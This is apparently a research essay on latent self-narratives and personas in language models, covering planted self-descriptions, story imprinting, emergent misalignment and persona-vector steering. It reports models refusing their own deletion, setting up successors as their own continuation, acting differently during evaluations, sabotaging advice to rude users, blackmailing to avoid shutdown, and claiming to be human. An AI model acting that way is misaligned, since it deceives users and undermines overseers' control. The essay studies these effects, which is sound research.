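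**Stored memory.** Commercial assistants usually insert saved facts about the user into the system prompt, where they can affect even a new conversation unless memory is off. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with such memories and questions from an unrelated domain. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted the response in 53% of the test cases. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

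Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found that irrelevant words in a prompt affected the output of all 13 models they tested. For instance, a model might predict that a man who likes yellow drives a school bus. This effect, which they called "semantic leakage", requires no self-narrative, though one could still interpret it as the model building a coherent picture of the man.

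In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested that interpretation by attributing the concept to somebody else. They compared "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is" with "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". For each prompt, they checked whether the completion was closer in meaning to koalas than the completion of a prompt that didn't mention koalas. By chance, this would happen half the time. It happened more often than that for all nine models when the prompt asked about Michael, and for four of them it happened more often than when the prompt asked about Henry.

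The effect extends to stereotypes. When a prompt mentioned that someone had walked past a flower shop or encountered something else with feminine associations, models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, up from 14.2%. Across all the concepts Chen and colleagues tested, incidental contact had 73% of the effect of active engagement, such as shopping at the flower shop.

A third-person control helps test whether a model has applied a description to itself. Researchers could compare "You are a junior employee" with "The person who booked this meeting room is a junior employee". If the model's code review is equally timid after both sentences, the word "junior" is enough to explain the effect, and the model need not have applied it to itself. The person described should have no connection to the code, because a model might reasonably treat a junior employee's code differently.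 Researchers often extract persona vectors with contrasting system prompts, so those vectors can also pick up the associations of words like "junior".

Telling the model to disregard a cue does not reliably remove the cue's effect. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that when models had a secret in their prompt and instructions to hide it, the secret still influenced the themes of their unrelated creative writing.

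Linnea's biography gave the model a new identity, which a length-matched control for the amount of added text shouldn't do. The same biography written about someone other than the model would be a better control. Researchers could also mix facts from several lives, as Sturgeon and colleagues did.

**Signs of a test.** A model may respond to signs that it is being tested instead of to the task. When the commenter tried to reproduce Berczi and colleagues' experiment with 15 questions and answers, Llama remarked that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. One of the twelve prompts in the librarian study accidentally included notes about what the hidden tests would check. The notes were the same in all four conditions, so they didn't favour any persona, but they made the task less like ordinary work. Adapting requests from real users, as Ji and colleagues did, reduces this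 problem. Researchers can also add an obvious sign of testing to half of the tasks to see whether it changes the result.

### A two-by-two design

Researchers who also want to know how a stored self-narrative and a cue combine can test a model before and after training, each time with and without the cue.

Suppose researchers train a chat model on documents that describe it as a junior employee, then measure how often it approves code with the double-charging bug. The cue is a system prompt that also calls the model a junior employee. Here, "base model" means the chat model before the extra training.

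| | Uncued | Cued |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 25% |
| Trained model | 18% | 35% |

The four rates give three separate effects:

- Uncued leak: 18 − 10 = 8 points
- Priming effect in the base model: 25 − 10 = 15 points
- Interaction: (35 − 18) − (25 − 10) = 2 points

The interaction is the cue's effect on the trained model minus its effect on the base model. Adding the training effect, the cue effect and the interaction to the base model's uncued rate of 10% gives the trained model's cued rate of 35%.

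Leaving out part of the design can mislead researchers. If they compared only the cued trained model with the uncued base model, they would find a difference of 25 points and might attribute all of it to the training. If they cued both models, they would find a difference of 10 points, which combines the uncued leak with the interaction between the training and the cue. Only a comparison of the two models without the cue isolates the 8 points caused by training alone. Even those 8 points could reflect a general leniency about code instead of a leak.

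A third-person cue would divide the priming effect further. If a sentence about some other junior employee raised the base model's approvals from 10% to 21%, the words alone would account for 11 of the effect's 15 percentage points, and applying them to the model would account for the other 4.

The interaction is much harder to measure than the leak because it depends on four noisy rates instead of two. With 500 independent reviews in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the leak and 7 for the interaction. The leak would be clearly above zero, but the interaction could be anywhere from −5 to 9. For an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 2 points, each cell would need

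*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.02² ≈ 12,800

reviews, or about 51,000 in total.

The sign of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds ratios, whereas the leak is positive on both scales. The cue has a slightly larger effect on the trained model in percentage points (17 compared with 15 for the base model), but it multiplies the trained model's odds of approval by only about 2.5, compared with 3.0 for the base model (from 10:90 to 25:75). Researchers who care about the interaction should therefore choose a scale before they see the data.

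In real experiments the interaction can be far larger than the leak. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, the models seemed well aligned, and misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers also tested a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code. With this prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when the mixture had just 20% insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% when it had 90%. If the prompt had worked by priming alone, the rates shouldn't have depended on how much insecure code was in the training data.

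A task that includes this prompt still counts as uncued, so a null result in one format is weak evidence that the model has stored no self-narrative. Researchers who have trained a model on a self-description should also test it on unrelated tasks in the format of the training documents, and compare the results with those of the model without that training.

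## Experiments that train in a self-description or a character

Researchers who train a self-narrative into a model have a ground truth that they lack with a commercial model, because they know what they put in the training data and have a copy of the model from before the training. If the trained copy approves more buggy code than the original, the training caused the difference. Researchers can also use the planted narrative to test questionnaires and probes. A method that fails to detect a junior-employee narrative in a model trained on hundreds of documents describing it as a junior employee is unlikely to detect that narrative in a model that picked it up by accident.

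However, this ground truth covers only the training data, not what the model learned from it. For example, a model trained on old names for birds may learn more than the vocabulary and answer questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

### Five definitions of "I"

Hao and Ho planted very little, only a definition of what "I" refers to. They used five:

- Weights: the file of trained parameters, which ends when no copy of it exists.
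- Instance: the process now running and its conversation, which ends with the process even if someone replays the conversation elsewhere.
- Family: the model's whole line of versions and successors, which ends when the line has no members left.
- Goal: whatever outcome the model is working towards, which ends when no system pursues it.
- Preferences: the model's stable dispositions, which end when nothing has them any more.

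For each definition, they fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues, each with a question about identity and an answer that followed the definition. Claude Opus 5 checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, or made a value judgement or a claim about experience. A model could learn from this data that it ends when its weights are gone, but not that this would be bad.

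The researchers then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of the five things and keep the others. Both options served the team equally well, so the model had no practical reason to refuse. In another test, the model chose which three things to carry over to a second deployment. The table shows the average change from the untrained models across the five models, in percentage points.

| What the model learned to identify with | Refuses to end it | Ranks it first to carry over | Ranks it in the top three |
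|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| Instance | +52 | +45 | +32 |
| Family | +27 | +55 | +71 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 | +26 |

The training didn't make the models more likely to refuse in general. In 14 of 20 cases, they became less likely to refuse to end something they had not learned to identify with. For example, the Family models' refusal rate fell by 17 to 35 points for every change except the end of their own line.

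In a further test, the models' choices again closely followed the definitions. The maintainer proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work to an identical deployment running elsewhere. The Weights models approved this 74% of the time, although they had often refused to let anyone delete every copy of their weights. When the replacement was an unrelated model, they approved only 18% of the time. The Instance models approved 11% of the time when the replacement was identical and 5% when it was unrelated, as expected, since their process ended either way. The untrained models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

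The definitions also affected how the models would set up a successor. The Family, Goal and Preferences models chose to train it as their own continuation, rather than as an independent model that follows the operator, 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained models.

The preference for survival must have come from outside the 1,200 dialogues. It most likely came from earlier training, since people and fictional machines in human writing mostly want to keep existing. If so, a developer who only tells a model what it is may also be unintentionally telling it what to protect.

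The evidence has some weaknesses. Hao and Ho trained each variant once, with a single random seed, and every test was a forced choice in a hypothetical scenario. One of the five baselines also rests on few answers, because the untrained gpt-oss-120b declined to answer most questions about its own deployment. Only 9 of its 64 responses about replacing its goal contained a decision. A rate based on nine answers has a standard error of up to 17 points, which alone can give the five-model average a standard error of about 3 points. That is small relative to a rise of 45 points but substantial relative to the Goal models' rise of 8.

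More importantly, all these decisions concern the model itself, so the tasks are cued and can't show that a self-description affects unrelated work. The same is true of an earlier experiment that Hao and Ho build on, in which Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. Those models developed preferences about shutdown, monitoring and memory, which also concern the model itself.

One result comes a little closer to an unrelated task. Hao and Ho asked whether the model would approve an unneeded copy of a deployment from an unrelated model family. The untrained models never did, and the trained ones approved it 13% to 29% of the time. Although the request concerns another system, it still asks for the model's approval. The training dialogues also discussed copies and sameness at length, which may have made copying seem normal. The researchers kept the options in a fixed order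 in this test, so a habit of picking one position could have contributed too.

A proper test for a leak would pose the same choice in a setting unrelated to AI. For example, a user could ask whether their company should delete the last backup of a retired accounting program. If the Weights models advised against this more than the Goal models did, their self-description would probably have affected their ordinary advice.

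### Descriptions of a model's habits

Two experiments that Marks and colleagues discuss changed ordinary output by training in a description. In the first, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When later told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The effect needed a persona prompt, so the description wasn't latent at the time.

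In the second, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

A request for Python code need not mention the model at all, so type hints in the response look much more like a leak than a refusal to be deleted does. But the training documents described the habit that the researchers measured. To start writing type hints, a model only has to apply the sentence "Llama Nemotron writes type hints during evaluations" to itself. Going from "Llama Nemotron is a junior employee" to listing a serious bug fourth in a code review also requires inferring how junior employees review code. A useful control would be to train Nemotron on the same documents with another model's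 name in them. If it adopted the habit just as readily, the documents would have taught it something about code written during evaluations and nothing about itself.

### Traits that come from stories

*Story Imprinting* trains a model on short stories about people, none of which describe the model, and tests whether the Assistant picks up the characters' traits.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one character asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking abruptly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the other 5,900, everyone is polite and the advice is good. An automated tester then asked the model for help in twelve situations that hadn't appeared in the stories, and either stayed polite or became insulting halfway through. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations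 in which the tester became insulting and in none of the polite ones. In one published example, a fine-tuned model gives sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping, then recommends bypassing the breaker after the user insults it.

GPT-4.1 trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users, so fine-tuning on stories isn't enough by itself to cause this behavior. The model might also treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reverse that advice in response. This seems to have happened with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, which sometimes reversed good advice after an insult even without sabotage training. The researchers therefore repeated the GPT-4.1 test with fixed user messages and found a similar pattern.

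A question about a circuit breaker is close to an uncued task, although the insult is aimed at the model. The result does not show a self-narrative. The model may have learned the rule "after an insult, give bad advice", which applies to any helpful speaker, without changing its account of what it is.

The stories in the second experiment were less explicit. They again showed a helper either working on spreadsheets or comforting someone through a hard time. The helper's dialogue was always useful and never stated a preference. Only the narration hinted at one, for instance by having the helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when someone mentioned a spreadsheet function. The researchers generated the dialogue first, added the narration separately, and discarded any story whose narration openly stated the preference.

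After training on stories whose characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, Kimi K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories whose characters seemed to dislike spreadsheets. The stories about enjoying spreadsheets also made the model more likely to choose logic puzzles over requests for comforting films or books (61%, up from 36%), while the stories about disliking them had little effect on that choice (32%).

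The stories never showed anyone choosing between tasks, so the model must have inferred an attitude from the characters' body language and then expressed it through its choices. But a forced choice between two tasks is still a direct test of the model's preferences. The quality of the spreadsheet work would be a more interesting measure of whether the attitude leaks into other behavior. A model that had absorbed the helper's dislike might check fewer cells, or it might do the job well anyway, exactly as the characters did.

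### The tracer method

*Story Imprinting* also has a way of finding out which characters influence the Assistant most. It works by giving different characters harmless, arbitrary habits, called tracers, and seeing which habit turns up in the Assistant:

1. Choose two types of character that differ in the property of interest, such as helpful people and dismissive people.
2. Give both types the same trigger and a different reaction to it. When someone tells them not to do something, the helpful characters start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows.
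3. Write 4,000 stories about each type, with the trigger in half of them, and fine-tune the model on all 8,000.
4. Hold ordinary conversations with the model, tell it not to do something, and count how often it brings up bees or crows.
5. Train another copy with the two reactions swapped, and average the results for each type of character.

The last step is there because a model might find bees easier to bring up than crows. Suppose, as a simplification, that each rate is the sum of the character's influence (*h* for helpful, *d* for dismissive) and the ease of the topic (*b* for bees, *c* for crows). Before the swap, the helpful characters' tracer appears at a rate of *h* + *b* and the dismissive characters' at *d* + *c*. After it, the rates are *h* + *c* and *d* + *b*. The difference between the averages is

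½[(*h* + *b*) + (*h* + *c*)] − ½[(*d* + *c*) + (*d* + *b*)] = *h* − *d*

so the topics cancel out.

The Assistant produced the helpful characters' tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20% when the dismissive characters were replaced by polite ones who asked for help instead of giving it. The Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

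But the model had learned both habits. When a system prompt made it dismissive, it used the dismissive characters' tracer more often than the other. In another version, the rival character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. That character's tracer usually became more frequent with each of these traits added to the system prompt. A base model gave broadly similar results when example dialogues set up a helpful or a dismissive speaker, so the effect doesn't depend on a company's post-training.

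The tracer depends on the speaker's manner, which is good evidence against simple word association. If the model had only learned that crows follow "don't", the speaker's manner wouldn't matter. The method is also attractive for studying latent self-narratives because it doesn't require asking the model about itself.

### Which university the Assistant resembles

Talking to a chat assistant is enough to show that it is more helpful than dismissive, so the researchers tried a property that isn't obvious from conversation. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of the helper's university, then filled it with either an elite university such as Harvard or MIT or a less prestigious one such as Middle Tennessee State. The name appeared on things like a cup, a sweatshirt or a diploma and had no role in the plot. Because they filled the blank last, the two sets of characters couldn't differ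 systematically in anything else.

When a user expressed confusion, GPT-4.1 produced the elite characters' tracer (an odd reference to otters or octopuses) 49.6% of the time and the other characters' tracer 21.7% of the time. The general finding held when the researchers changed the triggers, tracers and prose style.

Opinions transferred as well. In one dataset, characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, and characters from other universities argued for helping people alive today. The model trained on it gave future-focused answers to open questions about moral priorities 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random and 21.1% when they reversed the positions.

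In a second test, models chose between two fictional charities. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the model trained on future-focused elite characters and 69.2% for the model trained with randomly assigned universities. Almost all of the increase therefore came from training on the stories at all, and a comparison with only the original model would have wrongly attributed it to the universities.

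The researchers claim only that the network represents the Assistant as similar to Harvard graduates in a way that affects what it learns, not that the Assistant has a self-narrative of being one. The similarity could be incidental, because the Assistant and many people at MIT both know a lot about technical subjects. Deference to prestigious sources could also explain the effect, though the researchers cite work by Slocum and colleagues in which a source's credibility made little difference to what a model came to believe.

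Another possible explanation is how common the names are, rather than how prestigious. Harvard and MIT appear in text far more often than the University of Northern Iowa. A rare name may be a more distinctive cue, so the model ties one habit to that name and treats the other as the general rule. Zhao and colleagues found something like this with system prompts, where goblins spread less from prompts that the network represented as far from its default state. One could test this explanation with universities famous mainly for their football teams.

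The design would suit the code reviewer well. Researchers could write stories about people reviewing code, leaving a blank for the reviewer's job title, and then fill it with "junior developer" or "principal engineer". The two types of reviewer would react to the same trigger, such as a missing test, with different tracers. If the chat model's reviews then contained mostly the junior developers' tracer, regardless of which tracer the junior developers had been given, the model would in some sense resemble a junior developer while reviewing code. This result wouldn't show whether the resemblance also makes the model approve bugs, because the tracer is a habit that the researchers added.

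### Whether stories are evidence about the Assistant

The researchers point out that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. On that view, a training example changes the Assistant because it is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. But in these examples the Assistant just writes a story that a user asked for, as an ordinary assistant would. Pre-training is also very unlikely to have taught the model a character who brings up bees whenever someone says "don't".

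*Story Imprinting* offers a different description. Let *L*<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*) be the network's internal state just after the trigger *T* appears in a text *x*. In the stories, a behaviour *B* follows this state. After training, *B* also follows in a chat to the extent that *L*<sub>*T*</sub>(chat) is similar to *L*<sub>*T*</sub>(story). A helpful character and the Assistant produce similar states, so *B* carries over without the network needing to update any hypothesis about who the Assistant is.

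Supporters of the persona selection model can reasonably reply that the network could learn from the stories that helpful people talk about bees when told not to do something, and then apply this to the Assistant as another helpful person. Marks and colleagues already allow that a model can learn about the Assistant from plain statements, as with Pangolin, as well as from examples of its conduct. This explanation works, but it makes the theory looser, since almost any transfer could then be explained as learning a fact about some category that includes the Assistant.

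A preliminary result in the paper is some evidence against this reply. If the Assistant inherits facts about its category, one might expect stories about AIs to influence it more than stories about humans, but the researchers found no significantly greater transfer. The pattern-matching account also has a weakness. It doesn't specify how to calculate similarity in advance, so it can explain the effect of elite universities only after someone has found it.

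### What training data imply about the speaker

The persona selection model is better at explaining the effects of training on the Assistant's own answers. Under this model, emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered, is the result of an inference about what sort of character would write the insecure code in the training data.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a more mechanical explanation, in which fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures that keep the model aligned. If so, the model could become misaligned by losing some of what safety training added, without acquiring a bad character.

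Inoculation prompting, the remedy Anthropic used when Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks, helps to separate these explanations. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. If the code itself caused the misalignment, the wording of the request shouldn't matter.

The test isn't decisive, because the new request also changes how much there is to learn. The training loss on an example is −log P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the request and *y* is the code. If asking for insecure code raises the probability of *y* from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, and training will tend to change the weights less, which should also mean less erosion. Researchers could control for this by training the inoculated model for longer, until its weights have moved as far from the original as the other model's have.

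Other experiments are harder to explain by erosion of safety training. The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories gave bad advice to rude users and none to polite ones, whereas weakened safety training should have affected both. A model trained on old names for birds, which have nothing to do with safety, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

The bird-name result is perhaps the closest to a leak in this group of experiments. A question about the number of states doesn't mention the model and has a right answer, so character has little room to affect the response. Marks and colleagues interpret the result as training having raised the probability that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century. But the model could equally have learned that the text it is writing dates from that period, which is a belief about the document rather than the speaker.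 To separate the two, one could ask the trained model for a scene in which a present-day schoolteacher tells a class how many states there are. If the teacher says 50 while the Assistant still says 38, the model has attached the old date to the Assistant rather than to everything it writes.

### A persona created by the reward

Reinforcement learning can produce a character that nobody described in the training data. In one small experiment, a researcher rewarded two older chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for not identifying as AIs. The training used about 200 questions about identity, and another model scored each answer. The reward was

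0.6 × (absence of AI self-reference) + 0.2 × engagement + 0.2 × coherence

It didn't specify who the models should be instead. Mistral described itself as a Catholic woman, usually called Maria, who was typically an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. Llama produced a range of outdoorsy, working-class Americans, including a park ranger called Emily. When the researcher asked what they were if they weren't human, Mistral claimed to be a house cat and Llama claimed to be various wild animals.

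The reward seems to explain Mistral's human autobiography more simply than the idea that Maria had been there all along, underneath the Assistant. Before the researcher added the engagement score, the models had converged on flat denials and evasive answers. A speaker with a job and a family history gives more engaging answers than one who only denies being a machine, so the scoring rule favoured an autobiography. The reward doesn't explain why Mistral became Maria in particular. That could reflect Mistral's earlier training, the judge model's preferences or chance, and repeating the training with other seeds and judges would help distinguish between them.

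The researcher also asked both models 40 questions, mostly about politics, such as whether private citizens should be allowed to own semi-automatic rifles. The trained models answered more directly than the originals and took more progressive positions on most topics. The new persona could have caused this, but training for engagement may have made the models hedge less, which would reveal any leaning they already had. Training a third copy for engagement and coherence alone would show how much of the change came from the identity training. Mistral almost always began its answers to questions of opinion with details about itself, so its self-narrative wasn't latent.

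### How far a trained character spreads

Most of these experiments tested a model right after brief fine-tuning on one kind of data. Developers who try to shape a character as part of a full training run have had less success. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence deserves a lot of weight because Anthropic wants Claude's character to hold in every context and can train on far more data than the 1,200 dialogues Hao and Ho used.

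OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI before its reasoning post-training. This made the model less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training. It also didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent work, where models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same.

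Training on examples that resemble the test can also create a false impression of success. Anthropic had found that models in fictional scenarios would blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, training against similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail without reducing misalignment in separate audits. Similarly, a researcher who used examples of timid code review to train in a junior-employee narrative, then tested for it on code review, might measure only what the model had learned from those examples.

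Some training does spread further. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that first teaches a model the content of its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. The blog reports that this improves how the model generalises from later alignment training. A self-description might likewise have little effect until later training, when it could change how the model generalises from new examples.

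The story experiments conflict with Lindsey's remark less than they first appear to. Even with the right trigger, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories gave good advice in 84% of conversations. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data, but the tracers transferred much more weakly to a base model when the stories were diluted with text resembling pre-training data. A planted narrative therefore shows that a certain kind of transfer can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that transfer happens in a commercial model, where any one story is a tiny part of the data and a lot of training follows it.

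Researchers could help close this gap by varying when they train in the narrative. They could train one copy of a model on the junior-employee documents before its post-training and another copy afterwards, then have both review the payment system. If only the second copy approves the double-charging bug more often, ordinary post-training is enough to remove the effect.

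## Measuring and steering traits with persona vectors

If a planted self-narrative stops affecting a model's code reviews after further training, the training may have removed it or only left it too weak to change the verdict. Researchers with access to the network can look for it in the activations while the model works, without asking the model anything. The usual tool is the persona vector, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for traits such as sycophancy. But a model can have a trait without having a self-narrative, so the method tests for a self-narrative only indirectly.

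### How to extract a persona vector

The method starts from nothing more than a trait and a short description of it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe the trait, for example "deference: giving way to other people's judgement".
2. Have a capable language model write five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, and the other asks for its absence.
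3. Prepare 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and another 20 for testing later.
4. Have the model under study answer the first 20 questions under all ten prompts, for 200 answers in total.
5. Have a judge model score each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and keep only answers that match their prompt.
6. Record the activations at each layer for every token of each answer, and average them over the answer.
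7. At each layer, subtract the mean for the answers without the trait from the mean for the answers with it.
8. Steer the model with the vectors from several layers, and keep the one with the strongest effect.

If *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average activation for answer *i*, *S*⁺ is the set of answers with the trait and *S*⁻ the set without it, the persona vector is

*v* = (1/|*S*⁺|) Σ<sub>*i*∈*S*⁺</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub> − (1/|*S*⁻|) Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*⁻</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>

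For a new activation *h*, the projection and the steered activation are

*p* = *h*·*v* / ‖*v*‖ and *h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*.

Suppose a network had only three numbers per activation. Two deferential answers have average activations of (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 2), and two assertive ones have (0, 1, 4) and (2, 1, 2). The means are (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3), so *v* = (2, 1, −2), which has length 3. When the model reviews the change to the payment system, its average activation is (2, 4, 1), and its projection is (4 + 4 − 2) / 3 = 2. An earlier version of the model has an average activation of (1, 4, 3) on the same review, and its projection is (2 + 4 − 6) / 3 = 0. The current model is therefore two units further towards deference. Steering it with α = −2/3 changes its activation to about (0.67, 3.33, 2.33) and reduces its projection to 0.

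The effect of a given α depends on how long *v* is and how large the activations are. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) instead add *c*μ*v*/‖*v*‖, where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer. Setting *c* = 0.1 then always adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation, so researchers can compare strengths across models.

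It also helps to check whether the individual answers agree on the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the differences between paired answers pointed the same way as their average. In the example above, the two pairs differ by (4, 0, −4) and (0, 2, 0). Their cosine similarities with *v* are 0.94 and 0.33 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), so the second pair gives little support to this vector. A large distance between the two groups is weaker evidence that steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this distance and steering success across 50 behaviours, perhaps because groups can be far apart on average and still overlap a lot.

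### What the 2025 experiments found

Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with two small open models that are now old, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up facts). As Lambert describes, the projection at the last token of the prompt predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. This is useful for studying leaks because the measurement is taken before the model writes anything, so the wording of the answer can't affect it.

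They also fine-tuned models and found that the shift along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). Some of this correlation may come from how they made the data. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which reused the "evil" training set, describes it as 4,681 answers that Qwen generated under prompts designed to induce evil. The evil vector came from the same kind of prompts, so it isn't surprising that training on these answers moved a model along it. Training on invalid solutions to maths problems also made a model more evil. This result is more interesting for the study of leaks because a wrong calculation doesn't express malice.

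*Persona Vectors* screens training data by comparing each training example's activations with the base model's activations along a trait's persona vector. This flagged examples likely to change the trait, including some that ordinary content filters missed.

When steered with the evil vector at a strength of α = 0.5, a model gave slightly less ethical advice but stayed helpful. At 1.5 it suggested manipulation, and at 2.5 it produced extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. The researchers also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning does less to build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi later recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

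### Replications and extensions

The basic result also holds in newer models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pre-training. Results for a second model, Apertus, were broadly similar.

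*PERSONA* (2026) extracted ten vectors for the high and low ends of the Big Five personality traits. For nine of them, Lambert reports an almost perfectly linear relationship between steering strength and personality scores (*R*² above 0.94). The model's decisions may not have changed in the same way, since Han and colleagues found that models' answers to personality questionnaires predicted their behaviour poorly.

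The method works less well for traits that a model already shows. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. All nine traits related to agent work, such as being resourceful and collaborative, were natural in both models. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss.

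This matters because a self-narrative learned in post-training is likely to involve traits the model shows all the time. If a chat model is already very deferential, adding more deference may do nothing, so researchers should try subtracting it instead. But subtraction can be less reliable. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found that adding an altruism vector made Qwen2.5-7B more generous in economic games, while subtracting it had weaker and more variable effects. Strong subtraction even increased the model's offers in two games.

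Some traits can't be extracted in the usual way. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss to be evil, it refused, so they had no examples of the trait. They eventually steered the model with a vector taken from a fine-tuned copy. A model may also refuse to act out part of its self-narrative that it has learned not to express, so a refusal doesn't show that the narrative is absent.

### Projecting ordinary answers

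Researchers can apply persona vectors to uncued tasks by projecting a model's ordinary answers onto the vectors and comparing the result with a reference model's. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a design close to this one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness. They gave the trained models 50 neutral questions with no system prompt, projected the answers onto eight persona vectors and subtracted the base model's projections. Models trained on correct answers served as controls.

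Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased the most, and they increased more when the training data was more wrong. The models' behaviour on unrelated questions also changed. In the maths experiments, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

This shift could mean that the model had learned to regard itself as dishonest, but the vectors also respond to false text, whichever model processes it. When the untrained base model processed the false training data, its projections on the same three traits also rose as the data became more wrong. If the trained models' answers to the neutral questions contained more falsehoods, this simpler explanation could account for some of the shift. A good check would be to run the base model on the trained model's answers, so that both process exactly the same words. Any remaining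 difference would have to come from the weights.

The code reviewer could take a similar test. Researchers would give the model and a reference version of it several hundred ordinary code changes, with no system prompt, and record two projections on the deference vector:

- The projection at the last token of the prompt. Both models have read the same code and neither has written anything, so a difference can't come from the topic or from the wording of a review.
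- The average projection over a review. Both models should read the same set of reviews, including some by each of them, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model.

The reference should be an earlier version of the same model, such as a checkpoint from before its post-training, because the activations of unrelated models don't share a coordinate system. Training moves activations in many directions, so a shift towards deference is meaningful only if it is larger than the shifts along random directions and unrelated traits. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make shifts easier to compare by dividing each one by the spread of projections within the groups.

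### Steering the review

A projection shows only a correlation, so the next step is to subtract the deference vector during the review. If deference caused the timid verdict, the steered model should find the same bugs but block the change.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, shows that a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. Yap trained probes to predict several traits of an agent from the model's activations, then steered the model with the probes' directions. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate (*R*² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering with the tool-use direction made the model use more tools, while the risk direction only suppressed what the model was already doing.

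**Strength.** Researchers should try several strengths because the effect doesn't always grow steadily. In Yap's experiments, the unsteered agent used no tools in 38% of scenarios. Steering toward tool use at strength 2 raised this to 58%. At strength 3 it fell to 26%, and the agent made 4.26 tool calls per scenario instead of 1.34. A researcher who tested only strength 2 would have concluded that the direction discouraged tool use.

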